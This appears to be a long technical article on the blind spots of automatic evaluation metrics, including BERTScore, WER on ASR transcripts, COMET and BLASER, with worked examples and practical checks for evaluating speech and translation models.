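| Long-context understanding in large language models | Long-context dependence and context window limitations (90.1) | Interpretability and mechanistic understanding deficits (91.2) |
| Retrieval-augmented language models | Retrieval-augmented generation (89.6) | Program-aided and code-interpreted reasoning (89.8) |

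The first wrong prediction shares the word "understanding" with the reference, and the second has a similar grammatical pattern. Other wrong matches had even less in common with the reference. For "LLM-based automated program repair", the closest prediction was "scaling-law-guided model development", with a score of 86.7.

Zhou and colleagues partly blame the lack of rescaling. Rescaling would lower the scores from 91.2 to about 48 and from 90.1 to about 41, but the wrong prediction would still score higher.

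This is an unusually hard test for BERTScore. The phrases are only a few words long and come from one field, so they share much of their vocabulary. Scoring single phrases also means picking the best match from a list, which favours lucky matches. But short answers about a technical talk have some of the same features.

### Outputs that ignore the input

Some researchers try to reconstruct the speech a person is hearing from recordings of brain activity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, tested how well a fixed phrase would score if a system wrote it every time, whatever the recording. The last column is a conversion that assumes the default English model:

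| Fixed output | WER | Raw BERTScore | Rescaled with b = 0.831 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 95.3% | 0.868 | 0.22 |
| "the" | 96.5% | 0.826 | −0.03 |
| "In the eye the" | 96.4% | 0.814 | −0.10 |
| "I don't know" | 99.7% | 0.800 | −0.18 |

An earlier study reported a BERTScore of about 0.84 for text decoded from real brain recordings, lower than the score for "the the". A raw score of 0.84 is therefore no evidence that the earlier system learned anything from the brain. The comparison doesn't prove that it learned nothing, because the two studies may have used different recordings and settings.

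High precision probably explains why "the the" scores so well. Most English sentences contain "the", so both tokens in the output usually have a close match in the reference. Recall should be lower, because every word of the reference can only be matched with "the", but F1 averages the two.

Under the assumed baseline, rescaling would show that three of the four phrases are worthless and lower the earlier study's 0.84 to 0.05, but "the the" would still score 0.22. A question-answering system that gave the same empty reply to every question could also earn a respectable raw score.

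### One wrong word among many

These failures have a common cause. BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden words from their context. "Rose" and "fell" fit into many of the same sentences, as do "2%" and "20%", so the models tend to give them similar embeddings. BERTScore then averages over all the tokens, which further reduces the effect of a single wrong word.

Suppose a reference has 50 tokens. One output copies it exactly except for a wrong figure, which has a similarity of 0.90 to the right one. Another gives the correct answer in different words, with an average similarity of 0.93. If we ignore the small effect of the wrong figure on its neighbours' embeddings, the scores are:

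| Output | Raw score | Rescaled with b = 0.831 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording, wrong figure | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| Different wording, correct figure | 0.930 | 0.59 |

The wrong answer scores 40 points higher than the correct one on a 100-point scale. A better language model might reduce the gap, but even if it gave the wrong figure a similarity of zero, the wrong answer's score would fall only to 0.98.

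Matching tokens one by one also makes it hard to tell who did what to whom. In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which have the same words but different meanings. They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one. The rate was 69% with BERTScore and 53% with BLEU, where guessing would give 50%. They present the result as a sign of robustness, and BERTScore did better than the other untrained metrics, but it still ranked nearly a third of these comparisons wrongly.

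### Spoken question answering and summaries

In spoken question answering, BERTScore can reward a model for writing in the style of the references. Suppose an annotator wrote "The model was trained on 16 languages". The answer "16" is correct but matches few of the reference's tokens, while "The model was trained on 60 languages" is wrong but matches nearly all of them. Differences in length and wording between two systems can therefore affect BERTScore more than a difference in how many questions they answer correctly.

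This makes small gaps hard to interpret. The two NAVER LABS models that tied for first place at IWSLT 2026 had BERTScores of 0.428 and 0.400. With the English baseline, that gap would be less than 0.005 in raw similarity. The higher-scoring model may have answered more questions correctly, or it may just have phrased its answers more like the annotators'.

BERTScore can fail to penalise summaries that are too short or too long. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in various ways and checked whether the scores fell. For summarisation, they used 100 news articles, each with ten extra summaries as references. BERTScore's precision and F1 did not fall when they cut off the ends of summaries, and its recall did not fall when they replaced summaries with copies of the source.

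The formulas explain both results. Precision averages only over the tokens in the output, so cutting a sentence that matches poorly raises precision. In the worked example above, deleting "slightly" would raise precision from 0.940 to 0.955 and F1 from 0.947 to 0.955, if the other similarities stayed the same. Adding text can raise recall because it gives each reference token more possible matches, so a model that copies the whole talk can achieve high recall without summarising anything.

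Very long outputs have another advantage because the software ignores everything after the first 510 tokens. A summary that starts well and then adds a page of invented results can get the same score as one that stops before the invented part. Most abstracts fit within that limit, so the cut-off mainly affects outputs that are much too long.

Topic also affects the scores of summaries. MCIF uses the paper's abstract as the reference, and any summary of the same talk will probably mention the same method, data and task. A summary that reverses the main result still shares nearly all of that vocabulary. One that omits the background and explains the result in plain language may share much less, even though a listener might find it more useful.

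### The case for BERTScore

BERTScore was a clear improvement on the metrics it was meant to replace. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 14 translation directions from WMT18. On single sentences, it agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did in every direction:

| Translation direction | Kendall's tau, BLEU | Kendall's tau, BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Chinese to English | 0.178 | 0.264 |
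| English to Czech | 0.389 | 0.562 |
| English to Finnish | 0.355 | 0.546 |

For whole systems, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 in every translation direction except Turkish to English, where it was 0.499, compared with 0.657 for BLEU. That direction had only five systems, so one misjudged system could have caused the drop. BLEU also did very well in most directions, which left little room for improvement.

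The results for image captions were more mixed. Across 12 captioning systems, BERTScore's recall correlated with human judgement at 0.888, F1 at 0.322 and precision at −0.105. Precision falls when a caption mentions something that is in the picture but not in any reference. The same could happen when a model adds a correct detail to an answer. F1 is the usual choice for answers and summaries, but this result suggests that recall may sometimes be better if the outputs are of similar length.

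These tests mostly compared attempts to translate the same sentence or describe the same picture. Such outputs tend to be similar in length and content, so a fluent but false answer is less likely to outscore a correct one. The good correlations therefore don't contradict the failures above, and they may not hold for question answering.

BERTScore is also fast. It scored 2,998 translations in 15.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and it supports 104 languages without any human ratings. In the WMT25 results described earlier, it was still ahead of COMET-22 at both the system and segment level. It seems reasonable for comparing versions of one model during training, when the style and length of the outputs stay about the same, or for finding outputs unrelated to the reference.

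Newer methods are better than BERTScore at judging whether an answer is right. LLM judges beat it at ranking systems at WMT25, and SemDist with a sentence model beat it on HATS. In BackTrend, the LLM judge and the human annotators ranked the same two systems first and second. An LLM judge costs more to run, but it can do what a test of question answering needs, which is to compare the claims in two answers instead of matching their tokens.

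## Scoring speech that a model produces

WER, COMET and BERTScore all compare texts, so they can't score speech directly. Evaluators usually run the model's audio through an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system and score the transcript. For text-to-speech (TTS), where a model reads out a given text, they compute the WER between that text and the transcript. For speech-to-speech translation, they apply a translation metric to the transcript and call the result ASR-COMET or ASR-BLEU.

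This method measures the recogniser as well as the TTS model. Suppose a TTS model has to say "Tessa climbed over the stile" and does so perfectly, but the recogniser writes "Tess climbed over the style". Two of the five words differ, so the TTS model gets a WER of 40% for the recogniser's mistakes.

WER can also miss a mispronunciation. If the text is "the doctor prescribed antibiotics" and the model pronounces the last word "antibioptics", a recogniser that relies on context may still write "antibiotics". The WER is then 0%, although any listener would notice the mistake.

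### Errors charged to the speaking model

"Tess" and "style" are real recognition errors from *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026), which tested three recognisers on synthetic speech and on human recordings of the same sentences. On human audiobook recordings, the recogniser whose scores the paper was checking missed 1.5% of common words but 33% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. On a second set of recordings, with more names and numbers, it missed 67% of the very rare words.

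The researchers then counted a word as a TTS error only if all three recognisers missed it in every synthetic version of the sentence. For very rare audiobook words that at least one recogniser got right in the human recording, this lowered the error rate from 10.1% to 3.4% for one TTS model, F5-TTS, and from 13.4% to 4.7% for another, Kokoro. Under this rule, adding recognisers can never raise the rate, so part of the drop was automatic. About half of the remaining errors may be spelling variants, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". Nobody has listened to the disputed clips yet, so the true error rate is unknown.

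Ignoring every word that the recogniser misses in human speech removes many real TTS errors, because these words are often hard for the TTS model too. The other two recognisers found F5-TTS errors in 3.9% of these words, compared with 0.2% of the words that the first recogniser got right.

### Errors that the recogniser corrects

In *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, Luo and Wan (2026) studied text-to-speech for Chinese news. In one snooker report, the model read the score "13-11" as a range, roughly "thirteen through eleven", but the speech recogniser still transcribed the score correctly.

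Luo and Wan chose 110 passages likely to cause such mistakes and had people listen to the audio. The TTS model misread 55 of them, and in 46 of those cases at least one recogniser or setting still produced the correct text. The rate should be much lower in ordinary speech because these passages were chosen to be difficult.

Context explains some of these corrections. When the researchers transcribed the misread words alone, 18 of the 46 errors appeared in the transcripts. The results also depended heavily on the recogniser. On 97 clips with hidden errors from two TTS models, Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct text in 40 and Paraformer in two. Qwen3-ASR is built on a language model, which may help with unclear speech but makes it worse at catching mispronunciations.

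A low WER doesn't show that people can follow the speech easily. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of noise-removal software, found that modern recognisers transcribed the cleaned audio more accurately than people did and could hide the effect of leftover noise. *I Know You're Listening* (2025) found that Whisper's errors on synthetic speech did not match those of second-language listeners.

### The synthetic speech check in BiasInEar

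BiasInEar is a set of spoken quiz questions for testing audio language models. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, describe how they checked its 28,000 synthetic clips. They transcribed each clip with Whisper large-v3 and Omnilingual ASR, kept the lower of the two WERs, and sorted the clips into bands:

| WER | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 67.6% | 68.8% |
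| Above 0, up to 20% | 7.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| Above 20%, up to 60% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Above 60% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The researchers describe sampling 40 clips per language from each non-zero band for people to rate. That would make 120 clips per language, but the published ratings cover about 100:

| Language | Clips | Correct | Acceptable | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 81 (83%) | 11 (11%) | 6 (6%) |
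| Chinese | 100 | 86 (86%) | 7 (7%) | 7 (7%) |
| Korean | 100 | 75 (75%) | 17 (17%) | 8 (8%) |

"Acceptable" means a clip was understandable despite minor mispronunciations. The paper doesn't give the ratings for each band. But if at most 40 clips came from each band, at least 46 of the correct Chinese clips had a WER above 20%, as did at least 41 in English and 35 in Korean. Wei and colleagues attribute most mismatches to recognition errors and homophones. Short clips probably contributed too, because many contain only one answer option.

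A high WER therefore justifies listening to a clip but is weak grounds for discarding it. The check can't show how many errors the recognisers corrected, because nobody rated clips with a WER of zero. High-WER clips also make up a far larger share of the sample than of the dataset, so the 6% to 8% rated incorrect is not an estimate for the whole dataset.

### How the recogniser affects the ranking

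Some TTS systems generate several versions of a sentence and keep the one that a recogniser transcribes most accurately. This resembles reranking translations with COMET, and it has the same weakness if a similar recogniser then scores the result. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, tested this with three versions per sentence from F5-TTS. The columns show the WER according to three scoring recognisers:

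| Recogniser that chose the version | Whisper large-v3 | wav2vec 2.0 large | HuBERT large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 2.06% | 1.52% | 1.92% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 1.99% | **1.41%** | **1.74%** |
| Distil-Whisper large | **1.88%** | 1.45% | **1.74%** |

Whisper gave lower error rates to the versions chosen by the related Distil-Whisper, and the large wav2vec model gave lower error rates to those chosen by the small one. The gaps between the two methods are small, and Yu and Kang don't test whether they could be due to chance. The choice of recogniser makes a larger difference. The same audio in the first row scored 2.06% with one recogniser and 1.52% with another, so TTS error rates from papers that used different recognisers aren't comparable.

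Yu and Kang recommend reporting results from at least two families of recognisers. As with translation metrics, this helps only if the families make different errors. In a smaller test with 13 system configurations, WERs from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT correlated at 0.94, so using both would add little. WERs from two recognisers in the Whisper family correlated at −0.52.

The results from Borodin and colleagues also show how a ranking could change depending on how errors are counted. With one version per sentence, F5-TTS had a lower error rate than Kokoro when a single recogniser was used (1.51% against 2.26%), but a higher one when a word counted as an error only if all three recognisers missed it (0.63% against 0.43%). The researchers don't rank the two models, partly because the voices varied in different ways.

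*PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) reports scores from two recognisers and specifies in advance that, if they disagree, priority goes to the one with no connection to the benchmark's author or the TTS systems.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of "my dog died last night" is the same whether the voice sounds sad or delighted. Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, list ten qualities that listeners notice in speech:

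| Level | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Word | Correct sounds, stress on the right syllable |
| Sentence | Intonation, emphasis, placement of pauses, speed |
| Speaker | Emotion, expressiveness, a consistent voice, a voice that sounds human |

WER mainly covers the first of these. For the rest, evaluators often ask people to rate the audio from 1 to 5 and report the average, called the mean opinion score (MOS). Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the best systems now score so high that it is hard to tell them apart by MOS. Ratings also vary with the listener and the playback equipment.

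Speech-quality predictors are neural networks that estimate the MOS from audio, much as COMET estimates translation ratings. They can fail on unfamiliar kinds of audio. DNSMOS, for example, was trained on recordings processed to remove noise, but developers often use it for synthetic speech. *WTMOS* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of the DNSMOS score had a rank correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.72 on the NISQA speech-quality data, but −0.05 and 0.10 on two collections of synthetic speech, SOMOS and TTSDS2.

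Bamgbose and colleagues tested four predictors and four audio language models on 860 utterances labelled by three linguists. The utterances contained deliberate errors, such as a euphoric voice for a sentence about a dog's death and a pause in "I dropped my, keys". The predictors were more sensitive to problems with delivery and voice, and the language models to errors within words, but neither group was reliable across all ten qualities. Subtler natural errors would probably be harder to detect. People also find some qualities hard to judge consistently. The linguists' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 on stress within words but only 0.46 on expressiveness.

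Evaluators can also score qualities separately. To check whether a cloned voice resembles the original, they usually compute the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two voices. *STEB* (2026), a speech translation benchmark, has separate five-point scales for the transcript, the translation and the emotion. Training on a score that leaves out such qualities can make a model worse. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that TTS models rewarded for a low WER tend to produce monotonous speech.

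### Comparing speech without a transcript

BLASER scores speech translation directly from the audio. An encoder turns the source speech, the translated speech and a spoken reference into one embedding each, and speech with similar meaning gets similar embeddings even in different languages. The simpler version, which Chen, Duquenne and colleagues (2022) introduced in *BLASER*, averages two cosine similarities:

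BLASER = [cos(source, output) + cos(reference, output)] / 2

If the similarities are 0.70 and 0.80, the score is 0.75, on a scale from −1 to 1. A second version passes the embeddings to a small neural network trained on human ratings. Chen and colleagues standardised those ratings, so this version's scores have no fixed limits and can be negative, like those of the early COMET models. For example, one translation that people rated 3.5 out of 5 scored −0.1.

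These are the average correlations with human ratings of single sentences in seven translation directions:

| Metric | Uses a transcript | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ASR-BLEU | Yes | 0.31 |
| ASR-BERTScore | Yes | 0.45 |
| BLASER, cosine version | No | 0.49 |
| ASR-COMET | Yes | 0.52 |
| BLASER, trained version | No | 0.58 |

The trained version's correlation was lowest for English to German (0.33) and highest for English to Spanish (0.75). Its lead over ASR-COMET may be smaller today, because the comparison used older recognisers and the 2020 COMET model. BLASER has a clearer advantage for languages without a standard writing system, such as Hokkien, where a transcript may not be practical. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a newer version, BLASER 3, which needs no reference. It can predict scores for different rating methods, including MQM, so its scale depends on the method.

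Arya, Bhattacharjee and Prasanna (2026), in *S2SCORE*, add the quality of the voice. On translations from five languages into English, BLASER 2.0 had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with human ratings of meaning without a reference, and 0.60 with one. The reference-free version of S2SCORE did slightly better:

| Part of S2SCORE | Range | Correlation with people | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
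| Meaning | 0 to 1 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Naturalness | 1 to 5 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Similarity to the intended voice | −1 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Overall | 0 to 1 | 0.71 | – |

The software converts each part to a scale from 0 to 1 before combining them. A completely wrong translation could therefore score up to 0.53 if the voice sounds natural and matches the intended speaker. Anyone who cares mainly about accuracy should look at the meaning score separately.

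S2SCORE doesn't need a transcript to score a translation, but its meaning score was trained on xCOMET-XXL ratings of Whisper transcripts, so it may have picked up errors from both xCOMET-XXL and Whisper. S2SCORE doesn't yet cover emotion, rhythm or intonation.

### Listening to a translation or reading it

People might rate a translation differently when they hear it. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, tested this with German-to-English translations from nine WMT22 systems and a human translator. Crowd workers compared each translation with a written reference. One group read the translation and another heard it in a synthetic voice. The last column gives the ranking from WMT22's own crowd workers, who also read the translations:

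| System | Rank by reading | Rank by listening | WMT22 rank by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMT | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Online-G | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Online-W | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Lan-Bridge | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Human translation | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Some systems moved several places between the study's reading and listening rankings, but its reading ranking differed much more from WMT22's. Across all ten systems, the rank correlation was 0.78 between reading and listening, and −0.16 between the study's reading results and WMT22's. The changes between reading and listening could therefore easily come from the choice of raters and sentences.

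Haq and colleagues conclude that listening is substantially better than reading at separating systems. Listening tests showed significant differences in 23 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 for reading, but they also had about 14% more ratings, which makes differences easier to detect. Scores from two rounds of listening correlated only weakly, and the researchers don't report a second round of reading for comparison.

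*SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) had people rate the meaning and audio quality of speech from four translation systems, including its own. Every translation used the same speech software, so the study couldn't show how a system's own voice affects ratings. The session took each rater about 75 minutes, even with only 15 samples per translation direction.

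## Checks to run before scores are averaged or compared

A low score can come from a bad model, a blind spot in the metric or an outdated software package, and a model with useless output can still score reasonably well. A few simple checks usually reveal the cause. Evaluators should run them before averaging any scores, because averaging hides the evidence these checks rely on.

### Score worthless outputs first

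An evaluator can make control outputs in a few minutes. One file contains only blank lines. Another contains the real outputs in random order, so that they are paired with the wrong references. Others contain text in the wrong language, or repeat one fixed answer, such as "I don't know", on every line. The evaluator then scores these files with the same software, settings and references as the real outputs.

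Shuffled outputs are especially useful for BERTScore. Its standard baseline comes from unrelated web sentences, but shuffled answers about the same talks have the vocabulary, length and style of real ones. If real answers score 0.37 and shuffled ones 0.25 (invented figures), most of the 0.37 doesn't depend on answering the right question.

Each translation direction needs its own controls. Zouhar and colleagues found that CometKiwi gave blank translations an average score of 0.315 from English to German but 0.537 from German to English. A system that scored 0.55 would be well above the blank-translation average for English to German but barely above it for German to English.

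It also helps to test the model on meaningless input. For a speech benchmark, this could be silence or the audio of a different talk. Zhang and colleagues replaced brain recordings with random noise, and the system still ranked the correct answer first 66.3% of the time because the length of each recording revealed the answer. Accuracy fell to near chance when the recordings had a fixed length and the training and test data had no overlap in content.

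MCIF comes close to such a test, because some of its questions can be answered only from the audio or only from the video. Papi and colleagues report that the best speech model scored lower on the video-only questions and the best video model scored lower on the audio-only ones, but both still had BERTScores above 35 out of 100. No model averaged more than 46.1 for question answering across the four languages. Papi and colleagues suggest that the models used contextual cues. Similar wording probably also raised the scores, and scoring shuffled answers would show by how much.

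Scoring slightly damaged outputs tests whether a metric detects a particular kind of error. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) subtracts the score of each damaged translation from the score of the intact one, then standardises the differences within each metric so that metrics with different scales can be compared. Anyone copying the method should divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean, because subtracting the mean would make zero represent the average drop in score instead of no drop.

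### Check the range and read the worst outputs

The usual ranges below are rough guides based on results in earlier sections. Many papers multiply COMET and BERTScore by 100, so a reported COMET score of 83 normally means 0.83.

| Metric | Better | Theoretical range | Usual range | What other values suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | Lower | 0 to no limit | Under 10% on clear speech, up to 50% on difficult speech | Near 100%: most of the transcript is missing. Above 100%: loops, added text or the wrong task |
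| wmt20-comet-da | Higher | No limits | −1.5 to 1 | Far outside: someone multiplied by 100 |
| wmt22-comet-da | Higher | 0 to 1, not always enforced | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.45: possibly no better than a blank. Negative: probably an older model |
| MetricX | Lower | 0 to 25 | Under 6 | Negative: someone reversed the sign |
| BERTScore, raw | Higher | −1 to 1 | 0.85 to 0.95 | Below 0.8: blanks or a different language model |
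| BERTScore, rescaled | Higher | About −10.8 to 1 in English | 0.1 to 0.5 on MCIF | Negative: wrong language, refusals or blanks. Above 0.8: perhaps a raw score |

Blank outputs can sharply lower rescaled BERTScores. IQraQasim10 (2023), in *Warning*, a GitHub thread, quotes a software message stating that the raw score of an empty output is set to 0. With the English baseline of 0.831, a raw 0 becomes −4.92. If a model's answers average 0.35 and one in ten is replaced by a blank, the average falls to −0.18. Implementations also differ. Repro's *Zhang et al. (2020)*, the documentation for another library's version of BERTScore, states that this version returns 0 for precision, recall and F1 on empty input, whereas the original code returned a recall above zero. It is safest to count the blanks and report them separately.

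An average score can look normal despite a failure in one language. Gemma 3's summaries of MCIF talks have an average BERTScore of 9.5, which seems merely weak. The scores by language are 21.6 for English, 12.6 for Italian, 11.6 for German and −7.7 for Chinese. An evaluator should therefore check the minimum and maximum scores for each language and task, then read the ten or twenty worst outputs.

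People also need to read some high-scoring outputs, because some errors don't appear in a list of the worst automatic scores. When reviewers for *Omnilingual MT* compared human and automatic scores, they often found that a translation with one wrong key word had a low human score but a high automatic one.

### Compare with a metric of another kind

Two metrics built on the same language model can fail together, so the second metric should work differently. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, give a striking example. They scored 2,500 translations per system from English into Fongbe, a West African language:

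| System | COMET | BLEU | Raw BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.432 | 0.53 | 0.832 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.375 | 1.87 | 0.860 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.365 | 4.97 | 0.884 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.356 | 7.18 | 0.880 |

COMET ranks the systems in the reverse order of BLEU. Native and fluent speakers, who rated every system except Qwen, put Gemini first, which supports BLEU's ranking. COMET's encoder had no Fongbe in its training data, and all four COMET scores are in the range that blank or unrelated text gets in other languages. Scoring control outputs with COMET would probably have exposed the problem before anyone computed BLEU.

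The references were poor too. Adjovi and colleagues checked 50 and found some with garbled characters and at least one in Chinese. The human ratings covered only 50 sentences per system.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend running BLEU or chrF alongside COMET to catch malformed outputs, but *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) says never to use either to compare unrelated systems. In their data, a gain of 2 BLEU points matched human preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. Evaluators can follow both recommendations by using chrF to flag malformed outputs but not to choose a winner. The rule against comparing unrelated systems now looks too strict, though, because chrF ranked such systems better than COMET-22 did at WMT25.

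### Reading the odd scores in MCIF

With these checks in mind, an evaluator can work through the strangest values in MCIF's results, where every score is out of 100:

| Model and task | Score | What the outputs contained | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ola, transcribing short clips | WER 104.1 | Text from the slides | Broken output |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcribing whole talks | WER 92.9 | Only the start of a talk | Broken output |
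| GraniteSpeech, answering questions on whole talks | BERTScore −23.7 | Irrelevant passages or a full transcript | Broken output |
| MiniCPM-o-2, answering questions on whole talks | BERTScore −38.0 | Unknown | Broken output, perhaps exaggerated by blanks |
| MiniCPM-o-2, translating whole talks | COMET 24.9 | Unknown | Broken output |
| GraniteSpeech, translating short clips into Chinese | COMET 62.1 | Probably some English | Scoring fault |
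| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering questions on whole talks | BERTScore 46.1 | Answers | Scale convention |
| Ola, transcribing whole talks, varied instructions | WER 6.6 or 36.8 | Transcripts | Reporting error |

Ola translated the short clips with a respectable COMET score of 76.6, so its WER on the same clips comes from how it interpreted the instruction to transcribe, not from an inability to understand speech. Qwen2-Audio's WER is only slightly below 100, the score for an empty transcript.

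GraniteSpeech often replied in English regardless of the instruction's language. That can't be the main reason for its score of −23.7, because it scored −22.3 on the English questions alone. It probably explains the translation score of 62.1, since COMET only lightly penalizes output in the wrong language. Running a language identifier on the translations would confirm this or rule it out.

MiniCPM-o-2's translations had COMET scores of 24.6 in German and 25.2 in Chinese. Zouhar and colleagues used the same COMET model on other texts and found that blank lines scored 33.5 and 39.2. In English question answering, MiniCPM-o-2's score fell from 23.0 on short clips to −48.2 on whole talks. If about one answer in seven were blank, that alone could explain the fall. Papi and colleagues released all the outputs, so anyone can count the blank answers.

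No other model had a higher average than Gemini's 46.1, although that score looks like a failing mark. The last row gives two conflicting WERs for Ola, 6.6 in the overall results and 36.8 in the breakdown by language. They should be identical because all the speech is in English. Recomputing an average from its parts takes a minute and catches mistakes like this.

### Averages over different tasks

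One score without a limit can dominate an average. On short clips with a fixed instruction, Ola beat Qwen2-Audio at translation (76.6 against 74.9) and question answering (37.3 against 32.6) but had a WER of 104.1 against 31.7. The table combines 1 minus WER, COMET and BERTScore in four ways. The last column shows what would happen if Ola had looped and reached a WER of 400%:

| Method | Qwen2-Audio | Ola | Ola with a WER of 400% |
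|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.59 | 0.37 | −0.62 |
| Average after limiting each score to 0–1 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Median | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Tasks won | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The plain average penalizes a model that loops far more than one that fails without looping, though neither produces a usable transcript. Limiting each score before averaging removes that difference and still counts the failure as a zero. The median also reflects the failure, since Ola's would be about 0.7 if it transcribed as well as Qwen2-Audio, but it is the same whether the WER is 104% or 400%. Counting wins treats the failure as only one lost task, so Ola ranks as the better model even though it can't transcribe a short clip.

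*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) limits each part of a composite score to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging, so no model can gain from one extreme value. On two of the benchmark's twelve tasks, it also multiplies certain parts together and takes the square root. A model with 0.9 on one part and 0 on the other then gets 0, where an average would give it 0.45. Multiplying suits tasks where one part is worthless without the other.

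Their results also show that a model can win several tasks without having the best average score. Claude Opus 5 had the best score on five of the twelve tasks but did not have the best average in any of the three fields. In neuroscience, it won two tasks but scored about zero on the other three.

Limiting the scores doesn't give them the same zero point. A model that wrote nothing would get 0 for transcription and, after limiting, 0 for BERTScore, but about 0.36 for COMET. Avanesyan and colleagues measure the floor for each task by running a solution that uses no expert knowledge, and an upper reference point by reproducing a published method. These allow a normalised score:

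normalised score = (score − floor) / (expert score − floor)

They still prefer to publish the raw scores alongside the floor and the expert score, because the normalised score loses information when those two are close together.

Each system's average also needs to cover the same test items. For seven families of translation systems, the pseudo-reference study *In the Blind* reports almost no correlation (0.07) between human ratings and MetricX scores. The correlation became strongly negative when each family's average included only the documents for which MetricX had helped select that family's translation. A family's translation was selected when its score was unusually good, so each average came from documents that favored that family. Leaving out refusals or failed outputs can distort a comparison in the same way.

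### When the software changes the score

Two papers can report different COMET scores for identical translations if they used different versions of the COMET software. Zouhar and colleagues scored one system's English-to-German output with wmt22-comet-da and got 0.796 with version 1.1.2 and 0.837 with version 2.2.2. For English to Chinese, the newer version lowered the score from 0.911 to 0.862. On a 100-point scale, the system therefore scored 11.5 points higher in Chinese than in German with the old version, but only 2.5 points higher with the new one. It is easy to use the old version by accident because a computer with Python 3.7 installs it without a warning.

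Numerical precision matters as well. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 saves memory and time, but it ruined COMET:

| Direction | Score, 32-bit | Score, 8-bit | Pairwise accuracy, 32-bit | Pairwise accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.822 | 0.852 | 0.885 | 0.385 |
| German to English | 0.841 | 0.860 | 0.901 | 0.516 |
| English to Chinese | 0.842 | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.608 |
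| Chinese to English | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.717 | 0.475 |

Every score rose, so someone looking only at the averages might think the translations had improved. But the ranking of systems became little better than guessing, and for English to German it was worse than guessing. 16-bit precision is safe, since the scores were the same to three digits and a graphics card finished about 30% sooner.

Readers often can't tell which model produced a score. Of 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that Zouhar and colleagues examined, 50 (12%) named no specific COMET model. Their remedy is SacreCOMET, a small program that prints a signature to publish with the scores:

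`Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|unite-mup`

The signature's four parts are the Python version, the COMET software version, the precision (32-bit here) and the model. The program that generates the signature can also find the right paper to cite for a model. A matching signature rules out most software faults, but it doesn't cover the test set, the references or the tool that cut the speech into segments.

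WER and BERTScore need similar details. Papi and colleagues report using version 0.0.10 of the Whisper normaliser, and MCIF's *Installation* page offers the benchmark's scoring code as a package, so others can run the same version. According to *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, BERTScore added rescaling in version 0.3.0, so scores from earlier versions are raw unless someone rescaled them by hand.

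### Significant and noticeable differences

A significance test estimates how easily chance could produce a gap between two systems. It doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the gap, and a large enough test set makes almost any real difference significant. Suppose one system leads by 0.1 COMET points out of 100, and the difference between the two systems' scores on each segment has a standard deviation of 5 points. The p-value is about 0.53 with 1,000 segments, 0.05 with 10,000 and 0.0001 with 40,000. Adjovi and colleagues found that with 10,000 sentences every difference between their systems was significant.

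Kocmi and colleagues therefore asked how large a gap has to be before human raters prefer the same system. They used 6,530 pairs of systems with human ratings. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps, calculated how often the metric and the raters agreed, and fitted a smooth curve to the results. These are the gaps, in points out of 100, for four levels of agreement:

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
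|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| wmt22-comet-da | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

By this standard, choosing a system because it leads by 0.1 COMET points is little better than tossing a coin, even if the p-value is very small. The two software versions differed by 4.1 points, more than four times the gap needed for 90% agreement.

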